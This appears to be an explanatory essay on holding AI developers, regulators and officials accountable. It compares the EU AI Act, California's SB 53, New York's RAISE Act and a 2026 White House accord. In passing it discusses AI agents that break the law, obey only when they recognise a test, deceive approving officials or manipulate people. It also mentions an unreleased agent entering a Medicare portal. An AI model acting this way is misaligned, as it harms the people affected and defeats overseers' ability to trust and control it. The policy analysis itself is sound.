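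The main objection is that the proposal depends on the AI being aligned, which is in doubt. If developers could make a vastly more capable AI obey the law reliably, they could probably also make it leave power grids alone, and much of the original problem would disappear. If they could not, the AI might learn to state its legal duties without reliably following them.

This objection is weaker for an AI that already does what its owner wants, because training it to put the law before its owner's orders would protect everyone else. Law-following mainly addresses a person's misuse of a loyal system, and an AI that does not do what its owner wants needs a different remedy.

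Even a well-trained agent would sometimes break the law. If it did so in one task out of a million, it would commit 1,000 violations in a billion tasks, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. The law also has gaps, which a very capable agent could find faster than legislators could close them. For example, it could manipulate people in ways that no statute forbids.

Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether an agent always obeyed the law or only when it recognised a test. Holding the developer liable would therefore still be useful as a backup.

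### Public authorities that approve systems

Because developers may be unable to pay and the AI may not obey, responsibility could also fall on the authorities that let the system run. A regulator that licenses AI systems can refuse a license before anyone is harmed. Courts and voters can still hold its officials accountable after a developer has gone bankrupt. The officials would have to publish their reasons for each approval and name the person who signed it, so that a later inquiry could judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time.

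No Australian official had approved the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so none had to answer for letting it run. But ministers had to answer for what happened afterwards, including the email that went unread for a day and a half. The public knows about the delays because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and the government tabled almost 100 pages of them in November. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the review found "really good cybersecurity protections in place", but outsiders cannot check that claim without the full text.

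Blame can distort an official's decisions. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of bringing benefits of 100 and a 1% chance of doing harm of 5,000. Approving it is worth 99 − 50 = 49 on average, but an official who gets the blame for the harm and no credit for the benefits will refuse. A government that hopes for investment has the opposite bias. Australia wants AI companies to train their models there, partly because it expects to gain more access and influence. The same government would appoint the regulator that judges them.

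Officials who must approve a vastly more capable AI may also be unable to tell whether it is deceiving them. If so, having to explain their decision will not help them judge the AI, but it may still make them refuse approval when the evidence is poor. A developer racing a competitor has less reason to hold back in that situation.

### The rules in December 2026

Lawmakers have so far placed most duties on developers. The table compares three laws with the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026.

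| Rule | Main duties | Who can enforce it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
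| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Nobody | None |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion could be fined $1.2 billion in Europe and $1 million in California. If the chance of detection is 5%, the European fine deters only neglect that saves the company less than $60 million, and the Californian fine deters only neglect that saves it less than $50,000. Bot Mutiny reports that Walsh told the Guardian it was "almost impossible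 to fine them enough". That is fair for the American fines but less so for the European one, especially as the Commission can also order the model off the market.

These laws might not have covered the Medicare breach. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agent was an unreleased model. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires either death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that quietly reads a government's files may meet neither test. If developers have to report only serious harm, they can leave out the small failures that would give people the earliest warning.

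The accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, might still act against a company that falsely claims to follow the accord, as it has against companies that broke their public promises about privacy.

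The FTC was already investigating the industry, and an official confirmed on 30 September that the inquiry included Anthropic and OpenAI (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The FTC can demand documents and take a company to court. Senators can question executives in public but cannot fine them, so the influence of a Senate inquiry depends on whether voters, customers or other legislators act on its findings.
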